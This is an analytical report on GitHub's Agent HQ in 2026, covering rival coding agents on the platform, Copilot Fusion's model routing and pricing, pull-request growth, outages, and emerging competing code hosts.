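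Either side could have caused the delay. xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX has also bought Cursor, the code editor that Satya Nadella had most wanted to beat. SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build by early December, according to a DevOps.com report that month. An xAI agent on GitHub would now come from the owner of a direct competitor to VS Code, which gives both companies less reason to hurry. But Anthropic and OpenAI also sell products that compete with Copilot, so rivalry alone doesn't explain which companies have agents on GitHub.

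GitHub can best defend its neutrality by pointing out that it admitted the two rivals that mattered most. In the JetBrains survey from the summer of 2026, Claude Code was well ahead of Copilot in use at work, and Codex was not far behind Copilot. A host that wanted to protect its own agent would have started with weaker competitors. Agents that GitHub doesn't host can still open pull requests, and some outside tools can use Copilot's models. One is OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Companies can now see its model use in their Copilot reports, according to a notice listed with GitHub's *Copilot code review*.

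Still, GitHub chose which partner agents to include. Its documentation covers how customers can turn on a partner agent, but not how another company can become a partner.

### Agent apps

In June 2026, at Microsoft's Build conference, GitHub introduced agent apps, another way for its partners to offer agents on the platform. Customers install these agents from GitHub's marketplace and use them much like Claude or Codex, by assigning them an issue, mentioning them in a pull request or choosing them in the Agents tab. GitHub (2026) named nine launch partners: LaunchDarkly, Bright, Amplitude, Sonar, Endor Labs, Octopus Deploy, Packfiles, PagerDuty and Miro.

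These companies mostly sell services that programmers use before and after writing code. Before changing the discount calculation, the shop's team could ask Amplitude's agent how often customers enter a code twice. Once there is a pull request, LaunchDarkly's agent could put the change behind a feature flag, a switch that lets the team show it to 5% of customers first. PagerDuty's agent could then check the past 90 days of incidents for signs that this is a bad time to release the change. GitHub described a similar sequence for a change to a sign-up page, with Endor Labs' agent checking the outside packages that the change affected.

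An agent app is much less independent than a partner agent. For an agent app, the partner supplies a prompt, a choice of model, some tools and a connection to its own systems, but Copilot's cloud agent does the work, according to GitHub's documentation. Customers pay for the AI use through their Copilot subscription. Claude, a partner agent, comes with Anthropic's harness. If Google offered Jules as an agent app, it would have to leave out most of the software that makes Jules different from a Gemini model in Copilot.

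Agent apps are weak evidence of how GitHub treats its competitors, because each of the nine makes Copilot's agent more useful and none replaces it. They are economic complements to Copilot's agent, so by the platform argument GitHub should want more of them.

In June, companies that wanted to build an agent app had to be GitHub partners or join a waitlist. GitHub promised to let anyone build agent apps "over the coming months", including for use inside a single company, but it is unclear whether that has happened. The documentation describes agent apps as a preview and as built by GitHub's partners.

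### Features that only Copilot had

The rival agents get much of what Copilot's agent has. They work with the same repositories, issues and pull requests, developers can start them from the same places on GitHub, and their code goes through the same security scans. GitHub also gives them access to Copilot Memory, which was generous because it could easily have kept that advantage for its own agent.

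The clearest gap between Copilot and its rivals at launch was in VS Code, where GitHub marked background sessions "Copilot only". A developer who wanted Claude to work unattended had to send the task to GitHub's cloud.

GitHub has since closed some gaps. In April it let developers choose models for the rival agents. In October it previewed a feature that runs several models and harnesses on the same task in parallel and shows the results side by side. A separate model can recommend one result or combine ideas from several. The side-by-side comparison helps a rival with a better harness, because developers can see the difference on their own code.

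But the replacement for background sessions also seems to favour Copilot. Software called the Agent Host now keeps a session running on the developer's machine after they close the project window. GitHub described this for Copilot sessions and didn't say whether it works with Claude or Codex.

The Copilot app, a desktop program for directing many agents at once, may matter more. GitHub launched it as a technical preview in June. Each session works on its own copy of the code, so agents don't overwrite each other's changes, and Agent Merge can take a pull request through tests and review. In October, GitHub added projects, which can cover several repositories and run as many agents as needed (GitHub, 2026). Copilot can also operate other programs on the developer's computer, with permission.

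This is close to what GitHub had promised with mission control, the screen for managing several companies' agents. Yet neither announcement mentions running Claude or Codex in the app. In the October notice, GitHub invites developers to choose "the models and tools for the job", which covers the choice of models within GitHub's agent, but it doesn't mention choosing another company's agent. If the app becomes the main place where customers manage agents, and Claude and Codex aren't available there, they will lose far more than background sessions.

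In GitHub's defence, companies usually add new features first to software they control. GitHub wrote the Copilot harness and can change it quickly, but a feature for Claude may depend on Anthropic changing its development kit. Some differences also come from the labs. Copilot's agent can use models from several companies, while each rival agent uses only its maker's models, a restriction that Anthropic and OpenAI presumably prefer.

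### Who sets prices and defaults

GitHub sets the terms of Copilot plans but charges the labs' list prices for their models. It charged list price for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, as GitHub (2026) told customers, and for Gemini 4 Carbon in November.

GitHub's pricing is close to neutral for models from other companies, but Microsoft, GitHub's parent, sets the list price for its own models. Microsoft could set a low price for one of them to win work from Anthropic and OpenAI, which could match it only by cutting their own prices.

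The defaults lean more clearly towards Copilot. Claude and Codex are off until someone turns them on, and in a company an administrator must approve them at two levels. If the administrator never opens the agent settings, the company's developers can't assign an issue to Claude on GitHub. In October 2026 GitHub also made the Copilot harness the default for new sessions in VS Code, so developers get Copilot there unless they pick something else.

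GitHub also began turning on generally available Copilot features by default for business customers in the autumn, according to another notice listed by GitHub. The partner agents were still in preview in June, and the policy does not cover them if they still are.

Turning on a partner agent installs another company's app and lets it work on code that may be confidential. Many customers would object if GitHub did this without asking, so its caution is reasonable. GitHub was similarly cautious about Claude Fable 5.2's data retention.

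GitHub's rules for models affect Microsoft too. GitHub is retiring ten models from Copilot by 18 December 2026, and the last to go is Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*. The replacements switch on automatically unless an administrator has opted out.

### How Copilot Fusion works

GitHub released Copilot Fusion on 28 October 2026. A developer selects it from the same menu as the individual models, but it is software that chooses a model, or a mix of models, for each task. Developers set only the level of effort, which can be Standard, High or Max. GitHub (2026) described three ways in which Fusion can organise the work:

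- **Single.** One model does the whole task.
- **Cascade.** A cheaper model tries first. A check then either accepts the result or passes the task to a stronger model.
- **Critique.** One model writes a draft, another reviews it, and the first model revises it.

For the discount bug, Fusion might let a cheap model try a fix and accept the fix if it passes the check. If the fix didn't handle the customer who clicks twice, a stronger model could start again. The team would then pay for both attempts, so a cascade saves money only if the cheap model succeeds often enough.

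GitHub compared Fusion Max with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting. On an index of coding tests from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fusion Max scored within two points of Claude Code at about half the cost and with about 40% less time per task. The index has three equally weighted parts, including FrontierCode, which tests changes to repositories. Artificial Analysis published its own account in *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026), and also tested Devin Fusion, a similar system from Cognition.

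| System | Overall score | FrontierCode score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | 51 | $5.59 |
| Devin Fusion | 62 | 54 | $8.00 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 62 | 56 | $11.42 |

An outside firm measured the large saving, much of which came from Fusion using 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Claude Code. But Fusion's results were uneven. It had the best score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and a weaker one on questions about a repository. The five-point gap on FrontierCode, which tests the kind of work that ends in a pull request, is larger than the overall result suggests.

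The claim about time has less support. Franzen (2026) pointed out in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* that the testing firm's article contains no completion times, so the 40% is GitHub's own figure. He also distinguished the measured 51% saving from the "up to 77%" that Nadella advertised, which came from GitHub's own tests on a different benchmark.

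By 17 November, GitHub had a better result. Fusion Max completed 71.2% of the tasks in a newer version of Terminal-Bench, 5.4 percentage points ahead of both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It cost 57% less than Opus and 88% less than Fable, according to GitHub (2026). The result is more useful than one from a private test because the tasks and rules are public, but this was the kind of test on which Fusion had already done best.

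### Who chooses the supplier

A developer who assigns a bug to Claude chooses Anthropic's harness and models. With Fusion, the work runs in GitHub's harness, and GitHub's software chooses whose models to use. At launch, the choices included two Claude models and two from OpenAI. Both labs could still earn money from a Fusion task, but as suppliers whose models GitHub could replace without the developer doing anything.

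Nadella had said in the Patel interview that a company controlling the software around the models could switch to a cheaper one. Fusion makes that switch automatically, many times a day, so GitHub has begun choosing models for its customers as well as offering them.

Three weeks after the launch, GitHub added one of Microsoft's own models, MAI-Code-2, to Fusion Standard, the setting for everyday coding. The same update added Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 to Fusion Max and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to Fusion High.

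GitHub now has a financial reason to favour Microsoft's models when Fusion assigns tasks, and a developer would find it hard to tell whether it had done so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team gives Claude Sonnet 1,000 small tasks a month, each using $0.50 of computation, and Anthropic receives all $500. The team then switches to Fusion Standard, which sends 400 of the tasks to MAI-Code-2 at the same cost per task. Microsoft now receives $200 of the money, though no developer or administrator decided to replace Anthropic on those tasks. Neither of GitHub's announcements gives figures for how often Fusion picks each model, and there is no evidence that it favours Microsoft's.

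Fusion also came with a temporary 30% discount on model costs for paying customers. Work that costs $2.00 when a developer selects Opus 5.5 costs $1.40 when Fusion selects it. Introductory offers are common, but this one rewards customers for letting GitHub choose the model. GitHub announced no such discount for sessions with the Claude or Codex agents.

GitHub still has a good case for Fusion. Most developers don't want to compare model prices before fixing a bug. "They don't have to be constantly thinking about a model," Mario Rodriguez told Franzen. Hari Pokhrel, a software engineer at AT&T, said in GitHub's launch notice that colleagues used to pick a powerful model for a hard task and forget to switch back, and that Fusion had reduced unnecessary spending there.

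Customers also keep some control. Developers can see which model Fusion picks, or ignore Fusion and select a model themselves. Administrators can see which models Fusion draws on and remove any of them from it without banning them elsewhere, so a company that distrusts the arrangement can remove MAI-Code-2. Administrators can also make Fusion the default for everyone, which finance departments may well request after seeing the benchmark results.

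### From GitHub's harness to Microsoft's

On the day Fusion came out, Microsoft renamed the GitHub Copilot harness the Microsoft Copilot harness. The company was extending it to Copilot products well beyond coding. GitHub's engineers had built the harness, and it already ran Copilot's command-line tool, the Copilot app and Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents (Nopanen, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot harness across Foundry and Copilot Studio*).

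The GitHub Copilot SDK, which lets other programmers build on the same harness, became the Microsoft Copilot SDK. Version 2.0 followed on 17 November. *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a kit for building agents that can run anywhere and use models from any source.

Microsoft's internal tests suggest why it wants to own the harness. Microsoft (2026) reported that changing the model in Copilot Studio made little difference to how many tasks an agent completed, but replacing the older harness with GitHub's raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and 22.1 with an Anthropic one. The tests compared GitHub's harness with another Microsoft harness, so they don't show that it is better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But if harnesses matter this much, a partner agent's harness is a valuable part of what it brings to GitHub, and Microsoft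 is now standardising its products on a competing one.

Nopanen, who blogs about Microsoft's workplace software, calls this "a strong default" rather than lock-in, because developers can still bring their own harness to Microsoft's platforms. That is fair to customers, who can switch, but it still puts Anthropic and OpenAI at a disadvantage. Every improvement to the shared harness now benefits Microsoft's whole range of Copilot products, so GitHub's agent has far more engineering and money behind it than when Claude and Codex arrived.

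### A verdict on each test

GitHub is only partly neutral about which agents it admits. Letting in Claude and Codex matters more than the absence of the three missing agents, because Claude and Codex were the most likely to take work from Copilot. But GitHub decides who gets in, and a competitor it doesn't choose has to work from outside or, as an agent app, inside Copilot's harness.

GitHub is neutral in the features it offers on its website, but probably not elsewhere. Rival agents on the website get the same project context as Copilot and the same route to a pull request. In VS Code and the Copilot app, the newest tools for managing long-running work seem to be built around Copilot, which gives developers who want those tools a reason to switch to it.

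GitHub's pricing is fair to outside models, since it charges list prices for all of them apart from the Fusion discount, but its defaults are unequal. It is reasonably cautious to leave another company's agent off until a customer asks for it, but that doesn't explain why new sessions in VS Code should start with Copilot even for customers who have turned Claude on.

GitHub is not neutral toward its own product. It discounts its own system, lets administrators make it the default for everyone and has begun to include Microsoft's models in it. Companies with a product to sell often do such things, and customers may benefit. But a neutral host would not choose between suppliers while its parent company was one of them, at least not without publishing how often it chose each one.

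## Whether hosting rivals has kept agent work on GitHub

By the autumn of 2026, agents from many companies were opening record numbers of pull requests on GitHub. GitHub's executives had predicted this, but it would probably have happened without Agent HQ. The executives also wanted developers to start and supervise agents' work on GitHub, and there is much less evidence that this has happened.

### The October 2026 figures

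GitHub released its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), during the Universe conference on 28 October. The report covers the 12 months to 30 September 2026. Developers pushed code 17.9 billion times in that period, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, Constantin reported. A push sends saved changes to GitHub and can carry several commits. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub recalculated the earlier years using the same definitions and a 12-month window, and its totals generally include private repositories.

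Commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in a year. Merged pull requests rose from 402 million to 1.3 billion in two years (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

In September, more than 40% of pull requests started with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so it treats the figure as a minimum. It also counts pull requests rather than lines of code, and presumably includes drafts that a programmer later rewrote.

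GitHub put September's agent pull requests at 110 million, about six times as many as in March. With the two percentages, that gives a rough estimate of all the others:

| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a detected agent | About 18 million | 110 million |
| Share of all pull requests | 17% | Over 40% |
| All pull requests (calculated) | About 108 million | Up to 275 million |
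| No detected agent (calculated) | About 90 million | Up to 165 million |

Pull requests without a detected agent may therefore have grown by as much as 80% in six months. Some probably came from agents that GitHub couldn't detect. Even so, agents seem to have added a lot of work on GitHub, as well as taking over work that people did before. That may not be true of critical open-source projects, where aiworld.eu (2026) found that human-authored contributions rose from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, then fell for two consecutive months from March.

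### Why the figures don't measure Agent HQ

Suppose three developers at the online shop each fix a bug. One runs Claude Code on a laptop, another uses Codex in OpenAI's cloud, and the third assigns an issue to Claude on GitHub. Each agent opens a pull request in the shop's repository. If GitHub detects all three, it counts three agent pull requests, but only the third developer used Agent HQ.

The timing also suggests other causes. *Ninety million pull requests* (Brightmoor, 2026) reports that in April 2026 GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, blamed a sharp acceleration in agent use since mid-December for the strain on GitHub's systems. The acceleration began about seven weeks before Claude and Codex arrived in Copilot.

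GitHub said activity picked up around June, and mentioned better models, a wider range of agent tools and workflows, and more agents running in the cloud. It did not say which mattered most. The growth in cloud use could include partner agents, but it could equally include agents in OpenAI's cloud. GitHub's switch to AI credits in June also gave customers a reason to run fewer long sessions on GitHub.

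GitHub could settle the question by publishing the number of sessions that Claude and Codex run inside Copilot. It must have a good count, because it bills for every session, but it does not appear to have released one. The reported Octoverse figures don't separate one company's agents from another's. Companies like to publish flattering numbers, but they often say little about products in preview, so the missing count is only weak evidence that few people use the partner agents.

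### Which agents open the pull requests

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) provides the best available comparison. It tracks pull requests that carry an agent's mark in public repositories. The table shows the average for each weekday from 11 May to 31 October 2026.

| Agent | Pull requests per weekday | Type of count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 93,703 | Estimate |
| Codex | 28,566 | Estimate |
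| Cursor | 10,674 | Estimate |
| Jules | 5,043 | Exact |
| Copilot's agent | 2,687 | Exact |
| Devin | 1,357 | Exact |

Claude Code's count of public pull requests is about 35 times that of Copilot's agent, but the real gap could be quite different. Amplifying's *Methodology* explains that Copilot's agent, Jules and Devin act through their own bots or workflows, so their work is easy to count. The tracker finds Claude Code's work only when the agent signs it, and such estimates can vary by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next. Agents that sign everything also appear more active than agents that rarely do.

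The larger problem is that Amplifying has no data on private code. GitHub's September figure equals about 3.7 million agent pull requests a day, while these six agents averaged about 142,000 a weekday in public repositories. The periods differ, but the tracker evidently covers only a small fraction of the total. Copilot is strongest in large companies, which keep most of their code private, so the public figures probably understate its share. Pull requests from Copilot's agent also fall by 22% at weekends, as one would expect of a tool that people use at work, while Claude Code's barely change.

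Amplifying doesn't list the partner agents separately. If it counts a Claude session in Copilot as Claude Code, those sessions are an unknown part of the 93,703.

The figures for Jules and Devin are more useful for judging Agent HQ, because both agents were producing work on GitHub even though GitHub had probably still not added them. Together they opened more than 6,000 public pull requests each weekday, and Jules alone opened nearly twice as many as Copilot's agent.

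Earlier research found the same ranking among the three largest outside agents. Amplifying describes AgentPack, a dataset of 1.87 million public code edits from April to October 2025. It attributes 1.07 million to Claude Code, 670,000 to Codex and 186,000 to Cursor. Nearly all of these edits were made before GitHub announced Agent HQ.

Merge rates are a poor guide to whether teams accept one agent's changes more often than another's. Amplifying warns that the rates include developers who merge their own work in projects with no other members. A high rate can therefore reflect code that nobody else reviewed.

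Agents were also much less visible in the projects that other software depends on most. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind widely used packages for declared AI involvement and found it in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. These figures don't contradict GitHub's 40%, because developers can leave AI use undeclared and commits are not pull requests. But they suggest that agents' work is concentrated in private code and newer projects, which have less history to keep them on GitHub.

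### Copilot's subscribers and revenue

Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers in January 2026, a week before the launch, and roughly $1 billion in estimated annual revenue at the end of 2025. The subscriber count is a useful baseline, but because both figures predate the launch, neither can show whether hosting rivals attracted customers or stopped them leaving.

Copilot subscriber counts have been harder to interpret since October, when GitHub made the Copilot subscription optional for companies on GitHub Enterprise. If a company with 2,000 Copilot seats dropped its subscription, the count could fall by 2,000 even as the company's developers ran more agents than before.

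Revenue, by contrast, can overstate what Microsoft gains from hosting rival agents. A Claude session that uses $2.00 of computation may add $2.00 to Copilot's revenue even if Microsoft passes most of it to Anthropic. Rising revenue would mean that customers were running more AI through Copilot, but Microsoft's profit could grow much more slowly. Investors would need to know how much revenue partner agents brought in and how much of it Microsoft kept to judge Agent HQ.

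Agents' code was coming to GitHub, but much of the money spent on AI coding went to companies other than Microsoft. Rojas wrote that companies' spending on AI coding had passed $34 billion in 2026, with two suppliers taking the large majority. He didn't name them, but Claude Code alone was bringing in over $14 billion a year by June.

### Growth and outages

All this code strained GitHub. The figures Kyle Daigle gave in June implied a fourteenfold rise in commits in a year. The Octoverse figures suggest a smaller rise, but they show 12.9 billion commits in the year to September 2025, whereas Daigle gave 1 billion for 2025, so the two must measure different things. By GitHub's later measure, commits rose less than threefold over the full year, though the 7.38 billion in September were more than five times the count a year earlier.

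Daigle told Latent Space that GitHub had designed its services to handle more people doing jobs of roughly the same size. Agents made the jobs larger, with bigger pushes, pull requests and repositories. More pull requests also meant more automated tests, which needed processors that GitHub didn't have. Many permission checks still relied on one old database, so a problem there could affect the whole site.

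GitHub started planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025. By April it had raised the target to thirty times, according to Brightmoor. More capacity would not have prevented the fault on 23 April, when GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved changes in order, silently undid earlier changes in some projects' main code. GitHub took three and a half hours to notice, and only because customers reported it. Losing approved work gives customers a much stronger reason to leave than a slow website does.

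In June, Daigle expected fewer availability problems in each of the next three months. On 17 August, GitHub had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (Tingyu, 2026). Another Chinese outlet, Xinzhiyuan (2026), reported that pushes and automatic tests stalled, developers could not merge pull requests, and Copilot also went down. GitHub listed two incidents in its availability report for September. On 3 November its status page recorded two more, one of which affected Git itself, and pull requests had problems again the next day.

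An outage like August's disrupts hosted agents more than local ones because their work runs on GitHub. A developer running Claude Code on a laptop could have kept editing and testing the discount fix, then pushed it when GitHub recovered, while a developer using Claude through Copilot would probably have had to wait.

### Rebuilding GitHub's storage

In October 2026 GitHub explained how it planned to cope, setting out a new design in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (Celenza, 2026). Smith (2026) explains in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math* that the old storage system, Spokes, keeps five full copies of each repository by default, and every copy takes part in every push. If four copies confirm a push in 0.1 seconds and the fifth takes 0.5 seconds (invented figures), the developer waits 0.5 seconds.

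The extra copies let GitHub spread requests across servers when many people or test machines want to read the code, but each copy adds a server that can delay a push. Agents increase both reads and pushes. An agent may push its work after almost every step, and each push can trigger thousands of reads as machines fetch the code to test and scan it.

A push contains the changed files and an instruction to move the pointer that marks a branch's latest version. In the new system, GitHub plans to require the copies to agree only on moving the pointer, rather than on the whole push. It will store the files in Azure and let separate machines handle checks and maintenance. In GitHub's own tests, the new system handled up to 35 times as many writes.

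By 21 October, GitHub had copied all but about one in ten million repositories to Azure, according to *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026). *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a system that would let thousands of agents push to one repository at once. But customers' daily work may not run on Azure yet, and faster storage alone will not fix the permissions database or prevent another merge fault.

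### Other places to keep code

Some of GitHub's competitors, including its own guests, have started building places to store code. They had reached very different stages by November 2026:

| System | Company | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Cursor | Store, review and merge customers' code | Early testing since 17 August |
| Entire | Entire | Host and review customers' code | Launched in October |
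| Code Storage | Pierre | Store repositories for other companies' apps | In use; OpenAI has agreed to buy Pierre |
| Pando | OpenAI | Store OpenAI's own code | Internal |
| Unnamed system | Anthropic | Store Anthropic's main code | Internal, according to Tingyu |
| Corigin | Corigin | Store every step of agents' work | In development |

Origin is the most direct threat because it comes with a popular code editor. Developers can create a repository there, ask colleagues for a review and merge the result without using GitHub. Cursor opened Origin for testing on the day of GitHub's long August outage, three days after SpaceX finished buying the company. Martí's *Git at any scale* describes Cursor's storage system, which keeps a permanent log of pushes in cloud storage and can rebuild a repository from it on any server. The system doesn't need several permanent copies of each repository, which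 suits agents that create many small projects and soon abandon them.

In March The Information reported that OpenAI's engineers kept running into GitHub outages and were building a replacement for internal use. OpenAI (2026) confirmed this on 2 November when it described the replacement, Pando. The system had handled real work since April and cut the typical time for a push by nearly 80%, according to Tingyu. Pando shows that OpenAI can run its own code host, but customers cannot use it.

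Two days later, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, whose software already displays files and changes in the Codex app. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to bring Code Storage's features into Codex and that the purchase still needs regulatory approval. OpenAI has not announced a full replacement for GitHub, but if the plan works, a user could assign a task, review the result and store the code without leaving Codex.

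Code Storage already holds a great deal of AI-written code. Lovable, a service that builds apps from written requests, was creating more than 8 million repositories a week there in August, according to figures from Pierre that Tingyu cites. That is roughly 35 million a month, compared with about 20 million a month for all of GitHub in April. Many of Lovable's repositories are probably tiny experiments that nobody will open again, and GitHub has grown since April. Still, Daigle's phrase "comes home to GitHub" no longer describes a large and growing kind of software.

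Established projects have been slower to move. 21CTO's *Git Is Unprepared for the AI Agent Coding Surge* reports that Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, announced he was taking Ghostty, a popular open-source command-line program, off GitHub because of frequent interruptions and slow pull requests. The record number of pushes to GitHub suggests that few others had followed him.

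Thomas Dohmke, who ran GitHub until 2025, now leads Entire. Bishop (2026) reports in *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents* that the company's hosting service replaces pull requests with Trails, where AI agents score each change so that developers can merge it without reading every line. GitHub has built much of its business around human review. If teams come to trust these scores, they will have less reason to stay for GitHub's review tools.

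Customers can use more than one host. In July, Entire (2026) began letting developers copy a GitHub repository to its network, where agents could read the code while the original stayed on GitHub. Matt Rickard, who is building Corigin, goes further in *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*. He wants to give every agent its own branch and save every step it takes, and he argues that GitHub "won't be the place that the work gets recorded". He has a competing product to sell, but customers could keep their GitHub accounts while agents did most of their work elsewhere and sent only the finished change to GitHub, where it would still count as a pull request.
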